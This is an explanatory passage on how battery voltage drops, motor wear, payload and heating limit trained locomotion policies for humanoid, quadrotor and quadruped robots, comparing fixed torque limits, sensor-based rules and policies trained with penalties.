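In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. At the peak of the jump, the joints produced 2.11 kilowatts of mechanical power, and the battery fell as low as 34.7 volts. Before the simulator included this voltage drop, the jump drew so much current that the robot's power failed. The researchers then reduced each simulated motor's torque and speed in proportion to the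 voltage, and penalized the policy when the voltage fell below 40 volts. The power did not fail in any later hardware trial, and the robot completed the full sequence in 14 of 15.

The policy does not sense the battery voltage on the real robot. It learned to avoid large voltage drops in simulation, where the researchers varied the size of the drop from 0.5 to 1.5 times its usual value. If an aging battery's voltage drop exceeded this range, the same jump commands could become unsafe again.

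Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, measured the effect of a looser thrust limit separately from the effect of sensing battery voltage. The default limit on their 38-gram drone holds the requested thrust to about twice the drone's weight, which leaves a reserve for steering and for a low battery. They raised the limit to about two and a half times the weight and trained one policy with a voltage reading and one without.

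| Policy | Time for 20 laps |
|---|---|
| Default limit, no voltage reading | 106.2 s |
| Higher limit, no voltage reading | About 99.7 s |
| Higher limit, with voltage reading | 95.2 s |

The middle value is calculated from the reported 4.5% difference between the last two. The looser limit saved about 6.5 seconds, and the voltage reading saved another 4.5 seconds. All three policies trained with a simulated battery, so the second saving came from sensing the voltage in flight. The reading also reduced the error in following a fast circle by 15.3%.

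Raising the battery voltage can make motors overheat. *Rhoban Football Club* (2019), from a humanoid robot football team, reports that the voltage dropped by up to 4 volts between the first and last motors of a leg during fast movements. A higher-voltage battery gave the legs much more torque, but the team's earlier motors often overheated with it, when the robots also walked in a lower crouch. The team could use the battery safely only with larger motors and a smoother gait.

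### Wear and payload

Kawaharazuka and colleagues compared a new motor with one that had run for over half a year and no longer turned well. After 90 seconds at the same force of 200 N, the motors' housing temperatures differed by about 15 °C. The researchers expect a larger difference in the core, where the damage occurs.

Wear can therefore also make a sensor-based limit inaccurate, because its thermal model describes a less worn motor. In simulation, the core temperature rose well above its 80 °C limit when the model's parameters were out of date. The researchers solved this by comparing the predicted housing temperature with the measured one and adjusting five of the model's parameters while the robot ran. The errors settled after about 20 minutes. Large changes in the parameters can also reveal a fault. In simulation, the software detected a broken temperature sensor after 400 seconds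 and a jammed muscle after 600.

A payload hardly changes the torque a motor can sustain, but it raises the torque walking requires. A 5 kg load makes the 16.2 kg Go2 31% heavier. If the torques rise in proportion, the motors produce 71% more heat. The ordinary policy's hottest motor was heading for 91 °C without a load, 61 °C above the simulated room temperature. A rise 71% larger would bring the motor to about 134 °C, close to the 131 °C that the full model predicts. A torque limit based on an unloaded test can therefore be safe for the gearbox and still allow the loaded robot to overheat.

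### Numbers, rules and trained policies

Suppose a knee motor wears until the same torque produces 20% more heat. The torque it can sustain continuously falls by 9%, but a fixed limit such as a 40 Nm clip stays the same until an engineer changes it.

When the motor warms sooner, a fixed rule based on a temperature sensor reduces the permitted torque sooner. The rule doesn't need to change, but its predictions will be too optimistic until someone, or a program like the one by Kawaharazuka and colleagues, updates the thermal model.

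A policy whose weights are fixed after training can respond only to changes in its inputs. The A1's policy can respond to the extra heat because motor temperature is one of its inputs. The Go2's policy does not receive motor temperature, so the robot would walk exactly as before and rely on its 14 °C margin. In the 26 °C test room, its hottest motor would rise from 72 to about 81 °C, still below the shutdown temperature. In a 35 °C room, the motor would reach about 90 °C and the robot would shut down.

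The criticism that fixed limits do not adapt to changing hardware therefore applies to a constant limit, but not to a rule that adjusts the limit using the right sensor. It applies equally to a policy trained with penalties if none of the policy's inputs reflects the change.

Training on varied conditions helps only within the range the designers chose. *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning* (2020) trained a small four-legged robot, Minitaur, at 14.8 to 16.8 volts. The researchers then cut the supply to 10 volts and hung a 500-gram weight on one side to test a method that adjusts the policy on the real robot. This adjustment requires new data from the changed robot, as it did for the Go1 after its thigh joint was locked. The motors therefore need a separate limit while the robot collects that data.
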